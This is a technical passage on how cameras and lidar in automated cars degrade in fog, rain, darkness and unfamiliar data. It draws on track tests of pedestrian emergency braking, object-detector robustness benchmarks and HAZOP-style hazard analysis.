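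Light from a pedestrian crosses the fog once to reach a camera, while a lidar pulse crosses it twice, out and back. At 40 metres in the denser fog, the camera keeps 9% of the contrast and the lidar keeps 0.8% of its signal. The camera is not necessarily the better sensor in fog, because a lidar can detect a very weak pulse against a dark background, while scattered light obscures the camera's remaining contrast.

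The equation also gives the range in fog. If a lidar can just detect a target at distance R₀ in clear air, it can just detect it in fog at the distance R for which

R = R₀ × exp(−αR)

A lidar that reaches 200 metres in clear air has a calculated range of 31 metres in fog with 50 metres of visibility. Quadrupling the laser power would double the clear-air range to 400 metres but extend the range in fog only to 39 metres. Eye-safety rules also limit the laser power.

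Dark clothing makes this worse. Suppose the 200 metres applies to a pale coat that reflects 80% of the laser light. A dark coat that reflects 10% returns an eighth of the signal, so the clear-air range falls by a factor of √8 to 71 metres. In the fog, the ranges are 31 metres for the pale coat and 21 metres for the dark one. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres to stop, on the assumptions used earlier for the car in the low sun. If it relied on this lidar alone, it would stop for the person in the pale coat and hit the person in the dark coat at just under 20 km/h. (A coat's colour is only a rough guide here, since some black dyes reflect infrared light well.)

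Sunlight also reduces the range, because it forces the receiver to use a higher threshold. Doubling the threshold cuts the clear-air range by 29%.

### Echoes from the fog itself

Fog droplets also reflect some of the pulse straight back to the sensor (backscatter), so the received signal is the sum of the object's weakened echo and the fog's echo. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) adopts a fog model in which the stronger echo determines the point. If the fog's echo is stronger, the beam produces a false point in front of the car instead of a point on the pedestrian farther away.

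Real lidars often report the two or three strongest echoes per beam, which should make this less likely. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how well that works. They parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from a lidar in an outdoor car park and used a fog machine to put patches of fog in between. Their in-house lidar recorded the complete returning signal for each beam, including what an ordinary lidar discards. They also made recordings without fog, so they knew where each object's echo should be.

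The researchers sorted the 7,527 frames in the 58 sequences by how much of the object's signal remained. Where at least 70% remained, the object's echo was among the two strongest on 79.7% of the beams aimed at an object. That share fell to 53.4% where 40% to 70% remained, and to 25.5% where less than 40% did. Counting the third-strongest echo raised the lowest share only to 34.9%, so a lidar that reports three echoes would have lost about two-thirds of its points on the cars in that group, which were at most 20 metres away.

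A 60% loss is not extreme. By the range equation, uniform fog with about 100 metres of visibility would cause the same loss for a car 15 metres away. Some of the missing echoes were still in the raw signal. The processing step that picks the strongest peaks had discarded them, and better processing could recover them. The percentages apply only to this sensor and this artificial fog.

Recordings from a moving vehicle give a direct figure for range. In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) used two recordings made in heavy fog to estimate an attenuation coefficient of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre, which corresponds to about 14 metres of visibility, and a maximum detection range of 17 to 19 metres. *MVDFusion* quotes an older range, from earlier work, of 15 metres for a Velodyne HDL-32E lidar in fog with an attenuation coefficient of 0.08 per metre. The newer range is longer although the fog was more than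 twice as dense. Laser power, target reflectivity and the definition of "range" all differ between such studies, so an analyst cannot apply a range from one lidar's data sheet or paper to another lidar.

Lee's method uses echoes from the fog to estimate how far the lidar can currently detect objects. In a separate set of test scenarios, it predicted the distance of first detection with an average error of about two metres. A car could use this estimate to slow down until its stopping distance fits within its detection range, or to detect that it is leaving its operational design domain.

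### Why chamber fog differs from road fog

A weather chamber lets engineers set the visibility, hold it steady and repeat a test. But the fog or rain in a chamber often differs from real weather in extent, droplets and variation from place to place, according to *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*. The chamber's walls can also disturb some sensors, notably radar. Ikeda and colleagues chose patchy outdoor fog because a dense patch in front of a car can hide part of the car while the rest of the scene stays clear.

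*Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) criticizes many fog models for assuming a fixed relationship between visibility and scattering, because two fogs with the same visibility but different droplet sizes can scatter laser light differently. A test report that gives only "visibility 50 m" therefore omits droplet size, which affects the result.

In an experiment summarised in *WeatherMamba*, Montalban and colleagues compared automotive lidars in artificial rain and fog. They found that how much the lidars degraded depended on their sensing technology as well as on the weather.

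### Rain, snow, dust and awkward surfaces

Rain in the air weakens a lidar signal much less than fog does. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* quotes a fall in lidar range from 2 kilometres to 1.2 kilometres in light rain of 2 millimetres an hour. If the range equation applies, this corresponds to an α of about 0.0004 per metre, and a target at 100 metres would lose only about 8% of its signal. Heavier rain weakens the signal more. At the distances that matter for emergency braking, water on the sensor's window and on the road is often a bigger problem than the drops in the air.

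A wet road reflects light partly like a mirror. When a lidar pulse hits it at a shallow angle, much of the light bounces forward and never returns, so the lidar records fewer points from the road ahead. Some of the light may hit another car and come back along the same path, and the lidar then places a ghost of that car below the road.

A large snowflake near a lidar sensor can return enough light to register as a solid point, and a cloud of dust behind a lorry can look like a solid object for a second or two. *Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* ranks such false points as the most severe effect of bad weather on lidar, ahead of shorter range and weaker echoes. The order may well be different for emergency braking, because a filter can remove many scattered false points but can't recover a pedestrian who returned no points at all.

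Some surfaces cause lidar errors even in clear weather. Absorbent materials, which *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* lists alongside fog and rain, return little light. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* notes that glass and water can give missing or odd returns. So can retroreflectors, the materials in road signs and safety vests that send light back towards its source. Their echo can be hundreds of times stronger than one from white paint. The excess light can overload the receiver and spill into neighbouring pixels, so that a road sign appears larger than it is and hides a person standing beside it.

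Even an ideal target returns fewer points as it gets farther away. If the 0.2-degree beam spacing from the earlier example also applies vertically, a person 1.7 metres tall returns a total of about 44 points at 40 metres and 7 at 100 metres. Fog or dark clothing reduces these numbers further.

### Reflective clothing on a test track

Retroreflective strips shine brightly in headlights, which should help a camera at night. Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested this in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crossing in the dark. All three cars used forward cameras for pedestrian braking, and two also had radar.

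The dummy crossed from either side of the road and wore one of four outfits: black clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. The strips followed a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person's movement. The crossing was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends. These runs all used low beams, and two further conditions combined high beams with black clothes and no lighting. Kidd and Spivey made up to three runs in each of the 26 conditions, stopping early when it was clear whether the car responded.

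The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The CR-V hit it in 84% of 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88% of 59, and the Forester in one of 53. The table gives the average speed reduction with low beams for the CR-V and CX-5, as reported in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A value of 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Car and lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
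|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, no lighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, no lighting | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Some of these results fit the physics. More light helped both cars detect the dummy in black, and so did high beams. With high beams, the CR-V slowed by 40% and the CX-5 by 68%. The results for the strips are harder to explain this way. Neither car slowed for a dummy wearing them under any lighting, although the CX-5 slowed for the same black clothes without strips. Kidd and Spivey do not know why, but they suggest that the systems may have registered separate bright segments instead of a complete human shape. If so, the camera recorded plenty of light, but the trained model could not interpret the pattern. The Forester detected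 the same dummy almost every time, so not every camera system has this problem.

These numbers are small, and Kidd and Spivey did not test them for statistical significance. The consistent zeros are more persuasive than differences like that between 53% and 62%. Road workers also wear the strips on bright fluorescent fabric, not on black.

### Four cars in the dark

The American motoring association AAA tested that kind of clothing later the same year. Its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes tests of a 2024 Honda Accord and a 2025 Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3 on a dry test track in California. Each car approached at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed at walking speed. At night, the cars used low beams and the track had no street lighting. The dummy wore either its standard clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective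 strips, which meet the highest American visibility class. Each car made five runs in each condition, and the table shows how many ended without a collision.

| Car | Day, standard clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
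| Total of 20 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

AAA had run the same night test in 2019 with earlier versions of these models. None braked, and all 16 runs ended in a collision, so avoiding 12 of 20 six years later is a large improvement.

At night, high-visibility clothing helped the Malibu but stopped the Accord from responding at all. These large, opposite effects nearly cancel out in the totals, which show almost no difference. Two separate organisations have each found a recent Honda that failed to brake for reflective clothing in the dark, so the result is less likely to be due to chance or a peculiarity of one test track.

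These failures appear to be functional insufficiencies, because AAA accepted only cars without warning lights and had dealers align the wheels and calibrate the sensors before testing. Tesla's sensors needed no calibration.

The individual runs give more detail than the counts. By day, the Accord began braking 11 to 12 metres from the dummy every time. At night with standard clothes, it did nothing in two runs. In another, it braked at about 6 metres and hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h. In the remaining two, it braked at 9 to 10 metres and stopped in time. The speed, dummy and lighting were nominally the same in these five night runs. One would expect this scatter from a detector working close to its limit, where a slight difference in the image decides whether a score passes the threshold.

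A car can also pass a test by a small margin. At night, with the dummy in standard clothes, the Camry braked about 13 metres away and stopped with at least 1.4 metres to spare. The Model 3 braked about 3 metres away and, in the four runs it passed, stopped with less than half a metre left. It had already slowed before braking because the test driver lifted off the accelerator after the warning, which slows an electric car noticeably. With the same clothes, the Model 3 did worse by day than at night, which optics does not explain. Its automatic braking never came on by day, and it hit the dummy in two of the five runs at about 26 km/h.

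With five runs per condition, a perfect score is weak evidence of reliability, because a car that fails one time in three would still pass all five 13% of the time. Failures are more informative. Five collisions in five runs at full speed leave little doubt that a limit exists, and the change in results from day to night shows roughly where it lies.

Researchers choose the conditions in track tests, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often these conditions matter on the road. The 59% collision rate in the IIHS tests would change if the researchers dropped one outfit or added another, so it does not measure a driver's chance of hitting a pedestrian. Crash records are better evidence for both. Kidd and Spivey cite an earlier finding that pedestrian braking cuts police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has no such benefit on unlit roads at night. Nearly three-quarters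 of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in darkness.

Track tests also reveal only the limits that somebody thought to test. In the standard IIHS night test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The Forester earned the top rating, "superior", in that test, and the CR-V earned "advanced". Researchers had to change the clothes to discover that the CR-V did not respond at all to a dummy wearing reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey warn that the standard dummy may encourage manufacturers to design their software too narrowly, and they recommend varying its clothes.

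### Water on the windscreen

AAA had also tested emergency braking in simulated rain in 2021. According to AAA's *Rained Out*, the cars hit a stopped vehicle in 33% of runs at 35 mph (56 km/h). CarPro's *AAA Heavy Rain Affects Vehicle Safety Systems* reports that they did so in 17% of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h), and that the systems gave no warning that the water was affecting them. Cars with lane keeping assistance left their lane in 69% of runs.

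The engineers produced the rain with a tank on the test car and a nozzle above the windscreen, AAA's engineering director told Good Morning America. The spray covered the glass but left the air between the two cars dry, so the test mainly measured the effect of water directly in front of the camera and left out spray from other traffic. A windscreen that AAA had dirtied with insects, dirt and water made only a minor difference. That result is reassuring for the dirt AAA applied, but it does not justify removing "dirty windscreen" from a list of potential triggering conditions, because low sun would make the same dirt scatter far more light into the camera.

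### The American rule on pedestrian braking

A US rule would make performance in the dark a legal requirement, but its deadline may move. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 in May 2024, requiring automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. That November, the agency granted parts of several petitions against the rule (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). A court challenge has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

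On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving large manufacturers until September 2031 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate, two years longer than the current deadline. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, although the press release's headline, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a final decision. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary government tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

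AAA's improvement from 0 to 12 of 20 is consistent with this because AAA tested at only 40 km/h. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the standard covers pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 72 km/h needs more than three times as much road to stop once it brakes, and must detect the pedestrian from farther away. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension an unnecessary delay that endangers road users. Until the agency issues a final rule, the deadline for large manufacturers remains September 2029.

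## Dataset experiments: how trained detectors fail on degraded and unfamiliar data

A track test shows what one car does in a few chosen conditions, while researchers can run a trained detector on thousands of recorded scenes, often altered to imitate fog, snow or a damaged sensor. Dataset experiments test the detector separately from the rest of the car, so they are good evidence of which conditions weaken it but poor evidence of what the car would do next.

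### From a weak signal to a wrong object list

The last layer of a typical detector adds up evidence for each candidate box. Real networks use hundreds of numbers, called features, most of which have no simple meaning, but two are enough to show the principle. Let a be the strength of an upright outline and b the strength of a head-and-shoulders shape, each between 0 and 1 in the training images. Suppose training has produced this rule for pedestrians:

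z = 6a + 3b − 5

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In ordinary light, the pedestrian in the dark coat gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, so z is 2.8 and the score is 0.94. Low sun weakens the edges, and a falls to 0.5 and b to 0.6. This lowers z to −0.2 and the score to 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5, even though each feature fell by less than half.

The same rule can also produce false detections. Sunlight on a wet post might create a stronger outline than any in the training images, for example a = 1.2, while b is only 0.3. The score is then 0.96, which is higher than the real pedestrian's score in good light.

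A detector's confidence score can stay high on unfamiliar input because the score doesn't measure how unusual the input is. Training adjusts the weights until a boundary separates pedestrians from other things in the training images, and the score depends on the distance from that boundary. An unfamiliar input can also lie far from the boundary on the pedestrian side, which gives it a high score. Developers can calibrate a detector so that 90% of the boxes scoring 0.9 are correct, but this holds only for data similar to the data they used for calibration.

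### Three ways the road can differ from the data

Sometimes the street has the same kinds of people and cars as the training data, but low sun, fog or a new lidar with half as many beams changes the detector's input.

The frequency of object types can also change. In a made-up example, suppose a developer trains a detector in a city with one cyclist for every 20 pedestrians. The camera captures a blurred, distant figure, and a cyclist is four times as likely as a pedestrian to produce such an image. In that city, the odds are still five to one that the figure is a pedestrian, because pedestrians are so common. In a city with equal numbers of both, the odds are four to one that it is a cyclist. A detector that has learned the first city's frequencies will report a pedestrian in both, and the driving software will predict that the figure will move at walking speed. The image is equally good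 in both cities, so a check on image quality would not reveal the problem.

Finally, the road can contain objects that were absent from the training data, such as a lorry lying on its side with its roof towards the car. A detector with a fixed list of classes can only assign the lorry to one of them or treat it as background, even if the lidar receives hundreds of echoes from the roof. Whether an object counts as absent depends partly on how the dataset is labelled. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) counted eight object types in KITTI (a German driving dataset), four in the dataset of the robotaxi company Waymo, and 23 in nuScenes (recorded in Boston and Singapore).

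Most of the experiments below concern changed inputs, which researchers can produce in software.

### Corruption benchmarks

Researchers build a corruption benchmark by altering the sensor data in labelled recordings and keeping the labels. Because the streets, objects and sensors stay the same, any drop in a detector's score comes from the alteration.

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested 24 detectors on KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo recordings to which they had applied corruptions. They designed 27 types, each with five severities, covering weather, sensor noise, motion, distorted objects, and poor alignment between camera and lidar.

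The main measure in these experiments is average precision, which combines missed objects and false detections in one number from 0 to 100. The evaluator lowers the score threshold step by step and measures recall and precision at each step. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported boxes that are correct. Average precision is the mean precision over the range of recall. On nuScenes, the mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this number over ten object classes.

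The table shows nuScenes results for three of their detectors and, in the last column, a fusion detector from 2026. Each corruption figure is an average over the five severities.

| Condition | BEVFormer (camera) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) | RoboDistill, 2026 (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 | 70.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 69.0 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 66.1 | 68.8 |
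| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 | 68.0 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 | 68.6 |
| Fast-moving objects | 20.2 | 44.3 | 51.6 | 58.9 |
| Lidar's field of view narrowed | – | 20.8 | 27.2 | 47.3 |

Across all the corruptions that apply to each detector, BEVFormer lost 45% of its score, CenterPoint 16% and BEVFusion 11%. Dong and colleagues conclude that reliable 3D detection requires lidar unless developers find more robust camera-only models.

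Training data strongly affected how well detectors handled simulated weather. KITTI contains only clear daytime scenes, and every detector trained on it lost more than 35% of its score for cars in the simulated snow and rain. Most detectors trained on nuScenes, which includes rain, lost far less. Errors in correcting for the car's own movement were a worse problem for lidar than weather. A lidar needs a fraction of a second to complete a sweep, so software shifts the points to allow for the car's movement during that time. Small errors added to this correction reduced the fusion detector TransFusion's score from 66.4 to 9.0.

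Some rows of the table are less informative than they look. To narrow the lidar's field of view, the researchers deleted every point outside an arc but kept the labels of the objects there. A lidar-only detector cannot find those objects, so much of the drop in its score reflects how much of the scene the researchers removed.

The sunlight row matters most for the car in the low sun, but it is the least convincing. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, scored no worse in simulated sunlight. The simulation adds a sun to a finished image but does not reproduce the shorter exposure and haze that a real sun causes. An analyst who trusted this row would remove low sun from the list of potential triggering conditions.

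*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a similar benchmark for lidar alone. It tests 34 models, some that detect objects and others that label each lidar point, on eight corruptions at three severities. One corruption imitates dark paint by deleting points from vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles, but not from pedestrians, so the benchmark does not test the case of the pedestrian in a dark coat.

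Dong and colleagues found that detectors with high scores on unaltered data also tended to score well on corrupted data. Kong and colleagues found that newer, more accurate models did not keep a larger share of their score, and sometimes kept a smaller one. These findings can both be true because the first concerns the score on corrupted data and the second concerns the share retained. For example, a detector that falls from 80 to 64 keeps 80% of its score and one that falls from 70 to 60 keeps 86%, but the first still scores higher. A developer choosing a detector for foggy roads needs the score in fog. The share retained is more useful as a warning that clear-weather results may be misleading.

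### Where camera-lidar fusion stands

Recent benchmarks focus on detectors that combine camera and lidar. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on nuScenes with 16 corruptions, including several that damage both sensors at once. On average, the detectors kept between 55% and 67% of their normal score, which combines mAP with the accuracy of each box's size, direction and other properties. Is-Fusion was the most accurate on unaltered data but kept only 62% of its score, while CMT kept the most, at 67%.

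Losing either some camera images or most of the lidar echoes from vehicles had little effect on the scores, but losing both together reduced them substantially.

A damaged sensor can also make the combined result worse than the healthy sensor's alone. Many fusion networks convert both sensors' data into features on an overhead grid, then mix the features in each cell in a way learned from clean data. If fog distorts the camera features, the mixture changes even in cells where the lidar data are good. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, tried to limit this by separating what both sensors can measure, such as an object's position and size, from what only one provides. The shared features changed less under corruption. Their detector, trained only on clean data, outperformed the recent models they compared it with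 on every type of corruption they tested.

*MambaFusion* (2026) reports some of the best current scores, with an mAP of 74.9 on unaltered nuScenes data and 68.5 under corruption, a relative loss of about 9%. Its detector did worse than an older fusion detector in snow, which degrades both the camera and the lidar.

RoboDistill, the detector in the last column of the table, lost less than 4% in each kind of simulated weather. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, built it around a large image model that they first trained to restore driving images, using all the corruption types in the benchmark. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), had warned against training on its corruptions because they were meant to measure how models handle unfamiliar conditions.

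The extra training raised the score in simulated rain on KITTI from 56.8 to 86.8. Some of the gain may come from additional driving images, which Song and colleagues added at the same time. The small weather losses show mainly that a detector can learn to handle these particular simulations, and are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in real weather that looks different.

In the same study, with the lidar's field of view narrowed, the fusion detector scored 47.34 and a lidar-only version scored 47.33. The cameras added almost nothing, even though they still covered the whole scene. A camera-only version, which this corruption does not affect, scored 53.3, so in this test the damaged lidar made the combined detector worse than the cameras alone. A developer who counts the camera as a backup for the lidar would need to test that assumption on the fused system.

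### Synthetic and recorded weather

*Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes the DENSE dataset as drawn from more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe, including real fog with 20 to 100 metres of visibility. Recordings of real bad weather usually come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the training data. If a detector does badly on them, researchers can't easily tell whether the weather or one of these other differences is the cause. Dong and colleagues give this as a reason for using synthetic corruptions, where only one thing changes.

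They also checked their simulations against the rainy and night-time scenes in nuScenes and found the results largely consistent. For cameras, however, the match was poor, and the simulation overstated the loss from rain. BEVFormer fell from 41.7 to 25.0 in synthetic rain but scored 44.0 in recorded rain, slightly more than in recorded sunshine. The simulated rain may have been heavier than the real rain, or the detector may have benefited from the rainy scenes in its training data.

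The night scenes produced much larger losses. BEVFusion's score fell from 67.5 by day to 39.5 at night, and CenterPoint's fell from 56.7 to 31.0. Darkness is unlikely to explain CenterPoint's loss, because it uses only lidar, which supplies its own light. The night recordings probably differ in other ways, perhaps in where the researchers drove or how often each object type appears. Dong and colleagues describe this problem with recorded data.

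In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy on synthetically corrupted images predicts accuracy in real bad conditions. They used many segmentation models, which assign a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel of a camera image. All were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street images. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on Cityscapes images altered with 15 types of synthetic corruption, and then on ACDC, a set of photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

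They compared the two sets of scores using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation between models' scores on one test that can be predicted from their scores on the other using a straight line.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
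| Average of all 15 | ACDC | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. This is reasonable for a rough overall ranking, but their own figures are evidence against relying on them for fog or darkness. Overlaying a picture of frost on the image predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a simulation's name is a poor guide to which real condition it represents. Synthetic snow looked unrealistic to people but still predicted performance well.

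Even a high correlation would not show how much performance drops in real conditions. If synthetic fog lowered every model's score by five points and real fog lowered it by thirty, the correlation could be perfect, but a safety estimate based on the synthetic result would be far too optimistic. These are also camera models that perform a different task, so lidar detectors may behave differently.

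Making simulated weather look more realistic does not show that test results will hold in real weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, adjusted its synthetic rain and snow until selected image statistics fell within the range of real photographs. The paper states that this check does not establish whether the models would rank the same in real weather.

### German cars and American cars

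A detector can also do badly in good weather because the objects are different from those in its training data. Wang and colleagues trained lidar detectors on each of five datasets and tested them on the other four. Their main results are for PointRCNN detecting cars. It scored 12.3 on Waymo's American data when trained on KITTI, which was recorded around Karlsruhe, compared with 67.9 when trained on Waymo data.

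The researchers first asked whether the detectors were missing cars or placing their boxes badly. They counted a box as correct only if the volume it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the total volume the two boxes covered. When they lowered this threshold to below 40%, detectors trained on other datasets did about as well on KITTI as the one trained on KITTI, which showed that those detectors had found most of the cars but placed the boxes badly.

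The main cause was the size of the cars. A lidar receives echoes only from the sides of a car that face it, so the detector must use the cars in its training data to estimate where the far side is. Suppose it puts a box 4 metres long, 1.6 wide and 1.5 high inside the true box of an American pickup, which measures 5 by 1.9 by 1.8 metres. The overlap is the ratio of the two volumes, 9.6 / 17.1, or 0.56. This is below the evaluator's threshold for a match, so it counts the pickup as missed and the box as a false detection.

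The researchers then tried several corrections on the detector trained in Germany.

| Correction | Score on Waymo | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | – |
| Add the average size difference to each finished box | 13.1 | 1% |
| Resize the cars in the German data and retrain | 49.4 | 67% |
| Retrain with ten labelled American scenes | 55.3 | 77% |
| Give each detected car its true size | 63.0 | 91% |
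| Train on Waymo data from the start | 67.9 | 100% |

The last correction before full training confirms that size accounts for most of the lost accuracy, but it is only a diagnostic because it needs the true sizes. Resizing the training cars needs only average dimensions, which a developer could get from sales or registration data. Adding the size difference to the predicted boxes hardly helped. It made many of them too big because the detector had already adjusted its estimates partway towards the larger cars.

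Fleets also differ in their lidar. Liu and colleagues imitated a change of sensor by removing 8, 16 or 20 of the lidar's beams, and found this among the more damaging corruptions for current fusion detectors. Resizing cars would not correct for the missing beams. Wang and colleagues concentrated on cars, so the car-size results do not show how well pedestrian detection transfers between countries.

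### Why an average score does not identify a hazard

The German detector's low score of 12.3 may not be disastrous for an emergency braking system. If the car is behind the American pickup, braking depends on the position of the pickup's rear, which the lidar measures directly, and the error lies mostly at the front. The same error could be dangerous when the car overtakes the pickup and pulls back in front of it, but the score does not distinguish between the two situations.

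A good average can also hide a severe failure. Across the KITTI corruptions, the lidar detector PV-RCNN averaged 72.6 for cars, the best result of the 11 detectors Dong and colleagues tested on that dataset. In fog, its score for cars fell only from 84.4 to 79.5, but its score for pedestrians fell from 54.5 to 0.7. Three other lidar detectors failed almost as completely on pedestrians in fog. In snow, PV-RCNN lost over a third of its score for cars but hardly any for pedestrians.

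The fog result is also somewhat suspect. The five severities range from about 600 metres of visibility to 50, and an average of 0.7 across them means the detector scored at most 3.4 even in the mildest fog. By the lidar range equation, that fog would remove only a third of the signal from a pedestrian at 40 metres. The detectors may depend heavily on echo strength, or the simulation may alter pedestrians in a way real fog does not. Fog remains only a potential triggering condition for these detectors until an engineer tests them in real fog.

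Averaging scores over severity levels can hide the severity at which a detector fails. The fusion detectors in Liu and colleagues' benchmark held steady in simulated fog with 300 and 150 metres of visibility, but lost much of their score at 50 metres. A manufacturer who wants to exclude dense fog from the operational design domain needs to know where between 150 and 50 metres the drop begins, and the average over the three levels doesn't show this.

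Recall also doesn't measure how long each miss lasts. Suppose a test set contains 20 pedestrians, each visible for 50 frames. One detector misses every pedestrian in two or three scattered frames, for a total of 50 misses. Another detects 19 of the pedestrians in every frame but never detects the twentieth. Both have a recall of 95%, but only the second detector misses a pedestrian for long enough that a crash is likely.

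To turn a benchmark result into a hazard analysis entry, an engineer has to break it down by object type, distance and severity, work out how long the error would last, and trace what the car would do in that time. Even a full breakdown covers only the conditions that the benchmark's designers chose. Kong and colleagues did not combine corruptions, and Dong and colleagues tested most of theirs one at a time, so a detector could score well in both benchmarks without being tested on a pedestrian in a dark coat against a low sun.

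## Worked analyses with guide words and cause chains

Safety engineers can use systematic procedures to find conditions that a benchmark's designers overlooked. Researchers have applied three of these procedures to cameras and lidar in enough detail for others to check the results. One uses guide words, another traces each condition through the perception pipeline, and the third examines a camera component by component.

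### From a valve to the sun

The chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the early 1970s to analyse chemical plants, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018). People from several disciplines divide the plant into items, list the parameters of each item, and combine every parameter with a short list of guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "as well as". For a valve, the parameter "flow" and the guide word "more" give "too much flow". The team then works out what could cause this, what would result, and what to do about it. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) explains that the team looks for deviations in a process rather than failures of a component. The team can therefore consider too much flow even when the valve works perfectly.

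The same procedure works for the car in the low sun. The analyst takes the light source as the location and its intensity as the parameter, then interprets each guide word for that parameter. These interpretations are illustrative, and another team might choose others.

| Guide word | Interpretation | Effect on the camera image |
|---|---|---|
| No | An unlit street on a moonless night | Almost nothing beyond the headlights |
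| More | The sun shines straight into the lens | Glare, with the dark coat only just above black |
| Less | Dusk, before the street lamps come on | Noise, or motion blur from a longer exposure |
| As well as | The sun also reflects off a shop window | A second patch of glare, perhaps over the pedestrian |
| Part of | A house blocks the sun on one side of the street | One half too bright and the other too dark |

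The team then traces each row to its consequences. The "more" row leads to the missed object already described, and the car holds its speed. The lidar is a possible safeguard.

Engineers turn the row into a test case by adding numbers. The street is dry and straight, and the sun is directly ahead, 3 degrees above the horizon. A dummy in a dark coat steps out 40 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car needs about 23 metres to stop, so the system passes if it adds the dummy to its object list by the time the car is 25 metres away, and keeps it on the list. That gives the system about a second to detect the dummy. The engineers repeat the run with the sun behind the car, and again with a pale coat, to find out whether the sun, the coat or only the two together cause a miss. They also test other sun angles to find where detection begins to fail.

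HAZOP is based on the assumption that a problem arises only when something deviates from the design intent, as *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) notes. This assumption fits learned perception poorly. A plant drawing specifies the intended flow through a valve, but sunlight has no intended brightness, and low sun on a clear evening is normal. To apply the guide word "more", the analyst has to take a baseline from the operational design domain or the training data ("more glare than in nearly all the training images"). The guide words also need adapting, and *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* notes that there is no systematic way to do this. The results therefore depend heavily on who does the analysis.

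### A checklist for computer vision

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied HAZOP to computer vision as a whole. They preferred it to FMEA and FTA because a team can use it before knowing much about the system, and because the guide words help people think of new problems.

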